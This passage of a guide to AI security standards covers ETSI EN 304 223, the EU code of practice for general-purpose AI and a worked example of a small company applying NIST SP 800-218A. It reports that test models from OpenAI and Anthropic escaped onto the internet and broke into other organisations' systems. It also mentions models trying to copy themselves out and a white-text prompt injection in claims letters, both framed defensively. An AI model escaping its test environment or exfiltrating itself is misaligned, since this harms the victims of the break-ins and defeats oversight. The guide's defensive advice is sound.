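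The fourth scenario is much more useful to a small team than anything in the NIST profiles. Its suggested measures are often free or informal versions of what a larger organisation would do.

| Provision | A larger organisation | The small organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Security training | Set up a training programme | Study free material from OWASP and the data protection regulator |
| 2.1 Risk assessment | Adopt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Describe on a wiki page how the team assesses risk |
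| 2.3 Audit trail | Use a platform that tracks every model and dataset | Use open-source tools to track versions |
| 2.5.1 Reporting risks | Keep a central register | Add tickets to the team's work board |
| 2.7 Checking suppliers | Ask for evidence that they follow the code | Ask too, but if there is none, read their documentation and note the findings |
| 3.1.2 Approving threat models | Hold a formal review before deployment | Skip the review and use templates in free diagram software |

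Sotiropoulos also explains that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. He says that testing how accurately people judge the system's output is "nice to have" for a small organisation.

Although some of the work is lighter for the small organisation, it carries out the same type of threat modelling as the large model provider, covering risks such as users getting round the model's safeguards. This is sensible, since a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

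Other advice fits small organisations less well. For training tailored to each job (1.1.1), the small organisation is advised to follow a "similar approach" to the chatbot scenario, which has separate courses for engineers, security chiefs, risk officers and IT operations staff, although in a team of four one person may do all of these jobs.

The guidance suits the small retailer less well, because the retailer shares the chatbot scenario with a hospital and a large enterprise. Sotiropoulos suggests some less demanding options for smaller organisations there, such as using code reviews as training. But for risk management, the scenario involves adopting NIST's framework and, for high-impact systems, escalating to a review by security, legal, compliance and business units. A shop whose chatbot answers questions about deliveries therefore gets more demanding instructions on risk management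 than a team building its own language model. The retailer can sensibly use the wiki page from the fourth scenario instead, since the measures are only examples and organisations may meet the provisions in other ways.

The guide is also stricter than the code on recommendations. Sotiropoulos writes that organisations are expected to follow them as well as the requirements, unless the type of model makes them inapplicable. A company that has met every "shall" provision but skipped some recommendations should be ready to explain why.

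### Certification, procurement and EU law

A standard gives assessors definite requirements to check a company against. ETSI points to a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to evaluate AI systems against EN 304 223. The standard doesn't require a certificate. In 2024 DSIT decided against creating a certification scheme, arguing that industry should lead one and that countries should first agree on the requirements. The European vote is a step towards that agreement.

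Some provisions are easy to certify. For example, an assessor can check whether a company has published a policy on reporting vulnerabilities (6.4). Provision 2.2 is harder to certify because it requires systems designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". For the reasons Vassilev gives, a certificate for this provision would be weak evidence that a system can withstand future attacks.

Public buyers have begun to use the text. NCSC Ireland's (2026) guidance on secure AI adoption for government departments has an appendix mapping the ETSI guidelines to CyFun, a general cybersecurity framework. A department could easily copy this mapping into a tender, though the mapping itself doesn't oblige any supplier to comply.

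Companies that meet a standard are presumed to meet the matching duties in an EU law if the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal as supporting that law. EN 304 223 does not appear to have this status. The Estonian standards body's entry for it, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. A company that follows all 72 provisions may therefore still have to show separately that it complies with the AI Act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, by contrast, is tied directly to duties in the Act.

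ETSI adds notes on how the parties in its standard correspond to those in the Act. Developers can be "providers", and so can system operators who modify a system. A small company that modifies a product it has bought may therefore have mandatory duties under the Act.

### Does the standard help a small supplier?

A small supplier can benefit a lot from a common standard. The text is free and only 16 pages long. A company that sells to customers in Ireland, Estonia and Britain can write one set of answers and send it to all of them, instead of filling in a different questionnaire for each. DSIT expects early adopters to stand out from their competitors, which is plausible for a young company with no reputation. Companies that adopted the British code in early 2025 had almost nothing to redo when the standard came out.

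The burden comes mainly from other companies. Under provision 2.7, anyone who works with an external provider must carry out due diligence on that provider and should ensure that it follows the code. If a large bank adopts the standard, it will question its software suppliers, and they will put the same questions to theirs. A five-person supplier at the end of that chain may have to answer for all 49 requirements. It also has to question its own cloud provider, which has little reason to reply individually. If customers start to insist on an outside assessment, the supplier will have to pay for one before it has earned anything from the contract.

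ETSI acknowledges that some provisions suit developers of open models less well. The provision on checking data refers them to clause 5.2.2 for the rules on open source, but that clause contains no such rules, so they have to rely on the implementation guide. The reference seems to be left over from the 2024 draft.

The standard probably helps small suppliers as long as customers accept a company's own written account of how it meets each requirement. Large customers would have asked about AI security anyway, and a short public list of requirements is easier to prepare for than a different set of questions from each customer. If customers come to expect certificates instead, the advantage will shift to companies that can spread the cost over many sales. A small supplier has no reason to buy a certificate until a customer requires one.

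## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI and its terms for smaller providers

Unlike EN 304 223, the code of practice for general-purpose AI is tied to a law, because the European Commission had it written to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. ("General-purpose AI model" is the Act's term for roughly what American guidance calls a foundation model.) Companies don't have to follow the code, but they must meet their duties under the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect those duties.

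### The duties and the code

The Act places the duties on a model's provider, normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, even if it does so free of charge. Article 53 requires every provider to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, which could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it.

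The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two correspond to Article 53 and are open to all providers. The third corresponds to Article 55, so it concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

A provider that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by doing what the code describes. The Commission expects other ways of showing compliance to involve more paperwork and less legal certainty. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) write in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

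The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, from Google and OpenAI to much smaller companies such as the French start-up Pleias. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported. Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models are popular with small developers, are not on the list. All of these companies must still meet their legal duties if they offer their models in the EU.

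| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce them for models released since the previous August |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement extends to older models |

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in 2026, did not change these dates. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). A recruitment firm that uses AI to screen job applicants therefore has more time to comply, but the original dates still apply to the company that supplies its language model.

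### How much computing makes a provider

Under its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (individual calculations) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

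Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, two to compute the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, which is about the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, therefore takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

That is seven times the threshold for a general-purpose model, but only a fourteenth of the threshold for systemic risk.

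Now suppose a small company downloads this model and fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens, about as much text as 400 novels. The same formula gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (50 × 10⁶) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. One third of 7.2 × 10²³ is 2.4 × 10²³, which is 100,000 times what the company uses. Even if it trained on its data ten times, or made a large error in the estimate, it would still be far below the threshold.

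The cost gap is just as wide. If a rented chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the fine-tuning takes an hour and 40 minutes and costs about $3. Reaching the one-third threshold would cost about $330,000, and training a model with 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million before salaries, data and failed attempts. Few small companies have that much to spend on one model, but a start-up with 40 staff and a large investor might.

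Many developers don't publish how much computing they used. If the company can't find out or estimate the figure, it should use one third of the relevant threshold instead, as the law firm Freshfields explains. That is 3.3 × 10²² for an ordinary general-purpose model, still about 14,000 times what the fine-tuning took, and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk.

Even above the threshold, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The final text also clarifies that the rule applies only to companies that modify someone else's model.

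The rule is good for small companies, but computing power is a poor measure of what a modification does. Fine-tuning that strips out a model's safeguards can take as little computing power as fine-tuning that teaches it tenancy law. The one-third figure is only an "indicative criterion" for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which leaves the Commission some discretion. A company that deliberately made a model more dangerous would be unwise to rely only on staying below the one-third threshold.

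A company below the threshold can still have duties under the Act. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who provides a chatbot has had to make sure that users know they are dealing with AI. But the duties to document a general-purpose model or protect its weights do not apply to the company, so for security it relies on voluntary guidance such as SP 800-218A and the British code.

A small company that trains its own model with more than 10²³ operations is a provider and has the Article 53 duties. The Commission supplies a form for the required documentation. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare that documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. PPC Land reports that a developer loses this exemption by charging for commercial use, or by collecting personal data in exchange for access, unless it uses the data only for security.

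### Managing systemic risk

The safety and security chapter has ten commitments. The first is to write a safety and security framework, which describes how the company will assess the risks of its models and what it will do about them. The company has to finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. The company then has to review the framework at least once a year.

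Every framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. The company also looks for other risks. For each risk, it gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

The company then compares the results with "risk tiers" it defined in advance. Each tier must be measurable and based at least partly on what the model can do. For cyberattacks, one tier might be the ability to break into a small company's network unaided, and the next the ability to break into a well-defended network unaided. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, and the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It may proceed only if the risk is acceptable after allowing a margin for the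 possibility that tests missed something or safeguards fail.

These tiers closely resemble the capability thresholds that GovAI researchers recommended for the American misuse guide, AI 800-1. AI 800-1 removed thresholds instead. Companies still set their own tiers and decide what is acceptable, as they do under AI 800-1, but the AI Office sees their reasoning and can challenge it.

### Protecting the weights

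Commitment 6 is the part of the code most like an ordinary security guide. It starts with a "security goal", a statement of which attackers the company intends to keep out. These must include outsiders who don't work for a government and the company's own staff. The goal should also reflect what the model can do now and what it is likely to be able to do later. A company whose next model might help people build weapons should therefore plan for more capable thieves before it finishes training that model.

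An appendix then lists measures in five areas:

- general security, such as strong authentication and prompt software updates;
- the unreleased weights themselves, including encryption and a register of every place where copies are stored;
- the interfaces through which people and programs reach the weights;
- insiders, including the possibility that a model might try to copy itself out;
- checks on whether all this works, including independent security reviews.

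A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the replacement in its report to the AI Office. It may also phase measures in as the model becomes more capable. SP 800-218A covers many of the same topics, but lets companies omit tasks based on cost and feasibility.

Commitment 6 stops applying once the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is also exempt from the start if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This makes sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download. But the text doesn't explain how to compare models with different strengths, so a provider whose model is worse than an open one at most things but much better at biology should not assume it is exempt.

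### Reports and deadlines

Before releasing a model, the provider sends the AI Office a model report. In it, the provider explains why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion, and describes the security goal and the measures taken. The provider also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see more than a score. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the full report may be up to 15 business days late, as long as the provider promptly sends a shorter one. Providers update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

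Serious incidents have much tighter deadlines, which run from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

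The provider must report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused it. The deadlines for these initial reports are in calendar days, while others in the chapter are in business days, so a company that discovers a power cut on Friday evening must report it by Sunday. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

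### What changes for a smaller provider

The chapter has special terms for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and for "small mid-caps", companies just above that size. By the EU's usual definition, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The corresponding limits for a small mid-cap are 750 staff, €150 million and €129 million. A start-up controlled by a large company generally has to count that company's staff and revenue too.

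| Subject | Larger provider | SME or small mid-cap |
|---|---|---|
| Model report | Full detail | Less detail, as far as its size and capacity make this necessary |
| Overseeing risk management | A board committee or independent body | One member of the supervisory board may take the main responsibility |
| Supporting and monitoring it | An executive who isn't also in charge of research or products | At least one executive, with no such restriction |
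| Checking that it is adequate | A designated person, backed by internal audit | A periodic review by the supervisory board |
| Giving outside evaluators free access to the model | Required, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an existing one | The same, but the AI Office may help |

The AI Office will presume that the arrangements in the table for oversight, monitoring and checking are good enough. A company can organise itself differently if it can defend the result. A start-up may have to, because its board is often just its founders, who would otherwise be supervising themselves.

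The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) studies this commitment and provides priorities and a detailed checklist. It is more concrete than the offer of help with outside evaluators, under which the AI Office "may provide support or resources" to smaller companies that ask. That help isn't guaranteed, so a company should ask well before its release date.

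Nearly all the other terms are the same for smaller providers. In the introduction to the chapter, Samwald and colleagues mention that smaller companies may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but they aren't fully exempt from any of the ten commitments. A 20-person provider may write a shorter report about its risks, but its size doesn't allow it to accept larger risks. Like Google, it has to test its model with state-of-the-art methods, keep out the attackers named in its security goal and meet the two-day deadline.

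This is the right place to draw the line, for the same reason that a small developer shouldn't skip the serious tests in AI 800-1. The more useful relief depends on the model, not the company. A provider of any size can skip the six-monthly updates and the public summaries if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the full process. For a small company a year behind the leaders, this could save more work than all the terms in the table.

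The maximum fine is also the same for smaller providers, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 million, 3% would be €60,000, but the maximum is still €15 million. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a fine that large is very unlikely, but a small provider can't use its revenue to work out the most it could be fined.

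### Nine months of drafting

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, small companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups, according to the announcement *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text came out in July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

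The process was less open than NIST's in one respect. Anyone could read the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), but the chairs invited written feedback only from participants and observers, through a survey. A small company that hadn't signed up the previous summer had no formal way to comment. Participants and observers had until 30 March, 19 days after publication, which was even less time than NIST gave for SP 800-218A.

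Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly relied on written comments and large online meetings. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that this gave big technology companies privileged influence over rules meant to restrain them. The Commission justified the separate workshops by saying that providers are the ones who have to follow the code, and it had promised to share the minutes with the other participants.

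The Commission had a point, since providers know best which tests and safeguards they can carry out. But minutes let others learn what a company argued only after the meeting. The arrangement also left out most small businesses, which build on models rather than provide them. These businesses have a strong interest in getting good documentation from their suppliers, but only the suppliers were in the private workshops to discuss how much to give.

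The companies' gains are harder to identify. The number of safety and security commitments fell from 16 in the March draft to ten in the final chapter, but the experts merged some of them, so the lower number doesn't prove that they weakened the text. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the industry didn't get everything it wanted.

The Commission consulted separately on its guidelines in April 2025. A spokesperson told The Stack that many European businesses modify existing models and should not be "unduly burdened" for making small changes. This comment is the clearest sign in the process that officials had small developers in mind. The one-third rule helps those developers more than any of the special terms in the code.

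### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Some developers of advanced models had to explain how they stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

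In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler interprets the requests as a sign that the cooperative period is over. He writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether they are covered, prepared their documents, and either signed the code or met the requirements of its three chapters in another way. He says it also expects them to have appointed a representative, a service his own company sells. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other people's models, so a start-up can now report a supplier that won't provide proper documentation.

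If the answers are unsatisfactory, the Commission can test a model itself, order the provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company for false, incomplete or misleading answers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before ordering measures, the Commission normally holds talks with the provider and can make any commitments the provider offers binding.

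The first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. During the summer, models they were testing reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Commission sent both companies requests in October and later asked for more detail. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security.

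By 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal case. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings might begin in December or January, but a spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, found that lawyers question whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests. The argument for applying it is that a provider's duty to assess risk also covers internal work on its models. The code supports that reading, since signatories agree to manage risks during development as well as after release, but a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the law.

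The Commission also has few people to check what providers tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three non-profits complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and called on the EU to build up its capacity to verify them.

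For a small company that only builds on another company's model, the greatest risk from enforcement is losing its supplier. If the Commission restricted a model, every product that relied on it in the EU could stop working or lose features. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but recommends writing software so that a company can switch models by changing a setting, without rebuilding the product. It would also help to try out an alternative once, and this preparation would be just as useful if the supplier raised its prices or had a long outage.

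## A worked example: a five-person company applies the guidance

The company is invented, and every estimate of its hours and costs is illustrative. It has five employees and sells a service to insurance brokers, who upload policies and claims letters and ask questions about them. It downloaded an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned it on its customers' documents, and runs it on rented cloud machines. Two engineers fine-tuned the model and built the service, a third looks after the cloud machines, and the other two employees handle sales and management.

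### Roles and model size

SP 800-218A (Booth et al.) counts fine-tuning as model development, so the company is an AI model producer. It is also an AI system producer because it builds software on the model. But it did none of the original training, so it can do only part of a model producer's work.

The model has eight billion parameters, clearly fewer than the "at least tens of billions" in the definition of a dual-use foundation model, so it is not one. SP 800-218A still applies because the model is generative AI, but AI 800-1, the draft on misuse, formally doesn't. The fine-tuning is far too small to give the company a model provider's duties under the EU's AI Act, as the calculation for a similar model showed. Data protection law applies because claims letters contain names, addresses and medical details.

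### Sorting the 48 tasks

The company sorts the tasks in SP 800-218A by how much of each it can do itself.

| Group | High | Medium | Low | Total | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do now | 9 | 7 | 2 | 18 | PO.2.1, PO.2.3, PO.5.1, PO.5.2, PS.1.1, PS.1.2, PS.1.3, PS.3.1, PS.3.2, PW.1.1, PW.1.2, PW.3.2, PW.4.1, PW.4.4, PW.6.1, PW.7.1, PW.8.1, RV.2.2 |
| Do in reduced form | 10 | 8 | 0 | 18 | PO.1.1, PO.1.2, PO.2.2, PO.3.1, PO.4.1, PW.2.1, PW.3.1, PW.5.1, PW.7.2, PW.8.2, PW.9.1, PW.9.2, RV.1.1, RV.1.2, RV.1.3, RV.2.1, RV.3.1, RV.3.3 |
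| Rely on a supplier | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | PO.3.2, PO.3.3, PO.5.3, PW.1.3, PW.3.3 |
| Leave out, with a written reason | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 | PO.1.3, PO.4.2, PS.2.1, PW.4.2, PW.6.2, RV.3.2, RV.3.4 |

"Do now" means the company carries out the task itself, though not every recommendation under it. Some of these tasks take minutes. The company did PW.4.1, which includes considering an existing model, when it downloaded one. PW.7.1 and PW.8.1 only require the company to decide which kinds of code review and testing to use. PO.2.3, on getting management's commitment, is easy in a company of five.

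The company includes every high-priority task but shortens ten of them. In the general SSDF, NIST expects the formality of each practice to vary between producers, so a one-page policy can be enough if people follow it.

| Tasks | The company's reduced version |
|---|---|
| PO.1.1, PO.1.2 | Write one page of security rules for its computers and its product, and review it once a year |
| PO.2.2 | Give each engineer half a day a year for free training material |
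| PO.3.1 | List the tools it uses and turn on the security checks they already include |
| PO.4.1 | Go through a six-line checklist before each release |
| PW.2.1 | Swap design reviews within the team and, once a year, with another company |
| PW.3.1 | Run simple automatic checks on documents, such as a search for hidden text, and read a sample |
| PW.5.1, RV.1.1 | Log every exchange but read only the suspicious ones, and subscribe to alerts about flaws in its software |
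| PW.7.2 | Have a colleague read each code change, and scan downloaded files for malware |
| PW.8.2, RV.1.2 | Run the same 200 test prompts before each release and once a month |
| PW.9.1, PW.9.2 | Keep safe default settings in one file, with a note on each |
| RV.1.3 | Publish an email address for reporting flaws and say when to expect a reply |
| RV.2.1, RV.3.1, RV.3.3 | Open a ticket for each flaw, note its cause and look for the same mistake elsewhere |

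Suppliers do most of the work on five tasks. The company's code-hosting provider updates the hosting system and records every change (PO.3.2, PO.3.3). The cloud provider supplies the login system and key storage, which are safer than anything three engineers would write themselves (PW.1.3). It also supplies the monitoring service for PO.5.3, but an employee has to turn it on and direct the alerts to a phone. Since nobody works at night, the company sets the most serious alert to disable the affected login automatically.

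The company found it harder to decide how to apply PW.3.3, which covers training with examples of attacks. If a small team without much experience adds such examples, its model could start refusing ordinary questions about fraud claims. The company therefore relies on any such training the original developer did, and includes attacks in its 200 test prompts to check that fine-tuning hasn't weakened the model's resistance.

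It leaves out seven tasks:

| Task | Written reason |
|---|---|
| PO.1.3: tell suppliers its security requirements | Its suppliers offer only standard terms, which it reads before choosing them |
| PO.4.2: set up a way to collect evidence for security checks | The release checklist already holds the results |
| PS.2.1: give customers a way to verify files | Customers receive answers, never model files |
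| PW.4.2: build secure components for reuse | It has one product and no shared components |
| PW.6.2: choose compiler and interpreter settings | It compiles nothing and uses a standard Python installation |
| RV.3.2: look for patterns in the causes of flaws | It has too few incidents to show a pattern |
| RV.3.4: review the development process after a flaw | The yearly review of this list covers it |

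The company records each reason with a date, the name of the person who decided, and what would reopen the question. For example, the reason for PS.2.1 will no longer hold if a broker wants to run the model on its own computers. NIST suggests keeping such records under PW.1.2 and re-evaluating approved exceptions periodically. The company put PW.1.2 in the "do now" group despite its medium priority because it would otherwise have no record of why it had skipped anything.

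### Ten tasks to start with

The 21 high-priority tasks are too many for a starting list, and so are the 18 in the "do now" group. So the company spends an afternoon listing what could go wrong, then picks the tasks that would do most to prevent it.

| Threat | First tasks | Illustrative hours |
|---|---|---|
| One broker's documents turn up in another broker's answers | PS.3.2, PW.3.2 | 10 |
| Somebody copies customers' documents with a stolen login | PO.5.1, PS.1.2, PS.1.3 | 12 |
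| A downloaded model file runs hidden code | PW.4.4, PW.6.1 | 4 |
| A claims letter contains hidden instructions to the model | PW.5.1 | 10 |
| A new version of the model gives bad answers | PS.3.1, RV.2.2 | 6 |

The ten tasks take about 42 hours, or one engineer's week. Six are high priority, two are medium and two are low. The company leaves the other 15 high-priority tasks for later. Staff training and written requirements will help keep the company secure for years, but they won't stop somebody with a stolen password this month.

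Making the table completes most of task PW.1.1, which covers assessing risks. The CD Foundation, an open-source software group, lists free tools for this task, such as Threagile, in *2.3 Produce Well-Secured Software (PW)*. A company with one product can manage with a single page.

A team that lists its own threats can easily miss one, so the company compares its table with the examples Booth and colleagues give under PW.1.1 and finds two it left out. One is prompts that overload the service. An overload would cost the company an afternoon's business, so it adds a limit on each customer's use to its list of work for the following month.

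The other is theft of the weights. Anyone can download the original model for free, so most of what a thief would get is not secret. But the fine-tuned part may repeat customers' text, so the company protects it for the same reason it protects the documents.

### Keeping brokers' documents apart

PS.3.2, which covers who may use a model trained on sensitive data, leads to the hardest design decision on the list. If the company fine-tunes one model on every broker's claims letters and offers it to all of them, an answer to one broker could reveal someone's medical history from another broker's letters.

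The company instead trains a separate adaptation layer for each broker, a small file of extra weights that takes up perhaps 100 megabytes. It keeps one copy of the original weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and adds a broker's layer when that broker asks a question. The layers for 30 brokers take up about 3 gigabytes in total. If a broker leaves and wants its data deleted, the company can delete that broker's documents, layer and logs without retraining anything for the others.

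This also limits poisoning. If somebody plants harmful text in one broker's files, only that broker's layer learns from it. But a broker with few documents gets a poorly trained layer. For those customers, the company can skip fine-tuning and have the model look up the documents when it answers a question.

### Loading a file that cannot run code

Files in Python's pickle format can run code when somebody opens them. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes the format as still pervasive in major machine-learning software and warns that people who download models from public sites have little protection against malicious files. Fickling is Trail of Bits' own scanner. Other scanners include Picklescan and ModelScan.

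Scanners can miss malicious models. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, uses Picklescan, which searches for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so an attacker can evade it by using a function that isn't on the list. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that had got past Picklescan.

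A format that cannot store code is the safer choice. Hugging Face developed Safetensors for this purpose. A Safetensors file has a short header that describes the tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up a model), followed by the numbers. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, loading the file cannot run arbitrary code, and a 100-megabyte limit on the header prevents a malformed file from using up the computer's memory. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says that it is now the default format on the site, so the company can probably find its 8-billion-parameter model in it.

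An outside audit supports the safety claim. Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI paid for the audit, which found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The audit report, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), does list such a weakness in a tool for converting older PyTorch files. Converting a pickle file requires opening it, so a company that has to convert one should use a separate machine with no customer data or passwords.

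The format covers only the weights, and some models also come with Python files that the loading software runs if the user turns on a setting called "trust_remote_code". The security company Checkmarx recommends rejecting models that need this setting and reviewing any code that comes with the weights, even when the weights are in a safe format. The five-person company leaves the setting off and chooses a model that works without it.

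All this takes perhaps an hour. But safe formats come under PW.6.1, a low-priority task, so a company working through the table in order of priority would reach them after 43 other tasks, long after opening its first downloaded model.

### Checking the hash

The company uses the common SHA-256 method, which turns a file of any size into a hash of 64 characters, and does the following:

1. It writes down the exact version of the model it wants, so that a later update cannot replace it unnoticed.
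2. It copies the published hash for each file. Developers often split large models into several files, and each has its own hash.
3. It downloads the files, computes their hashes with one command and has a program compare them with the published ones.
4. It saves the hashes in its own settings and has the server check them every time it loads the model.

The fourth step also detects changes that somebody makes after the download, whether by accident or on purpose.

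An attacker who takes over the page where the developer publishes both the file and its hash can replace both. NIST suggests that software producers post hashes on a well-secured website and keep verification data separate from the release files. The company should therefore look for the hash on the developer's own site if it downloads the model from somewhere else.

Some developers also sign their uploads cryptographically. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a signature guarantees where a file came from but not that it is safe. The same is true of a hash. If the developer published a model with a backdoor, the file will still pass the check.

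### Access, records and rollback

To control access, the company first turns on multi-factor login, which requires a code or device as well as a password, for its cloud, code and model-sharing accounts. In advice published with the security company Wiz, Hugging Face recommends using multi-factor login for Hugging Face accounts and testing models outside the live service.

It then borrows one idea from the control overlays that NIST is drafting, and sets up separate identities for its programs.

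| Identity | Customers' documents | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | Read one broker's files at a time | Read the original weights, write a new layer |
| Live service | Read the files of the broker who is asking | Read only |
| Monitoring program | No access | Check hashes only |
| Engineers, on an ordinary day | No access | No direct access |
| Two named administrators, in an emergency | Access, with an alert to the whole team | Access, with an alert to the whole team |

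The company has two administrators so that it isn't locked out if one of them is ill. The alert makes it harder for either of them to look through claims letters unnoticed.

To track provenance, the company keeps one text file per release. The file records the original model's name, version, source and hashes; which broker's documents the company used, when they arrived and who approved them; the version of the training code and its settings; the test results; and the hash of the new layer. Filling it in takes about ten minutes, and a script can do most of it. If a broker later reports that somebody tampered with its files in March, the company can see at once which layers were trained on them.

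So that it can roll back, the company keeps ten past layers for each of its 30 brokers. Because the original weights do not change, these layers take up only 30 gigabytes, which costs 75 cents a month at an illustrative price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte. The company also has to keep the old settings, instructions to the model and software versions, since an old layer may behave differently with new ones. It makes the archive read-only, as NIST suggests, so that an intruder or a faulty script can't overwrite it.

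The company decides in advance to roll back to an archived version if a new version fails any test that the old one passed, or if a customer sees another customer's data. It tests the rollback once on a quiet afternoon and times it. If the fault is in the original model, every archived version has it too, so the company will have to turn off the model's answers and let brokers search their documents by keyword.

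### Hidden instructions in a claims letter

Anyone who makes an insurance claim can send a broker a letter, so the company cannot trust the documents it processes. A claimant might add a line in white text that tells the model to describe the claim as approved, and no filter will catch every version of this trick.

The company therefore limits the harm a successful trick can do, mostly under PW.5.1. The model can read only the asking broker's files and cannot send messages, change records or open web pages. The service displays its answers as plain text, so they cannot run as code in the broker's browser. Each answer also shows the passage it relies on. A tricked model can still give a broker a wrong answer, but it can't email the broker's files to the claimant.

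### Design review by somebody who did not work on the design

Three parts of SP 800-218A are much harder to scale down for a company of five. One is PW.2.1, which calls for both automated checks and a design review by a qualified person who was not involved in the design. The general SSDF offers these as alternatives, and Booth and colleagues kept that wording in the December 2025 draft of its next version. A company that ran only automated checks would therefore meet PW.2.1 in the general SSDF but not in SP 800-218A.

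The automated part is easy to set up but achieves little here. For PW.2.1, CD Foundation's *1.3 Produce Well-Secured Software (PW)* suggests tools such as Dependabot, which looks for known flaws in the software libraries a product uses. This is useful, but it can't detect whether one broker's question can reach another broker's files. The company could also use a general-purpose AI model to check its design for gaps. That costs almost nothing and may well find something, though the model can check only what the engineers thought to write down.

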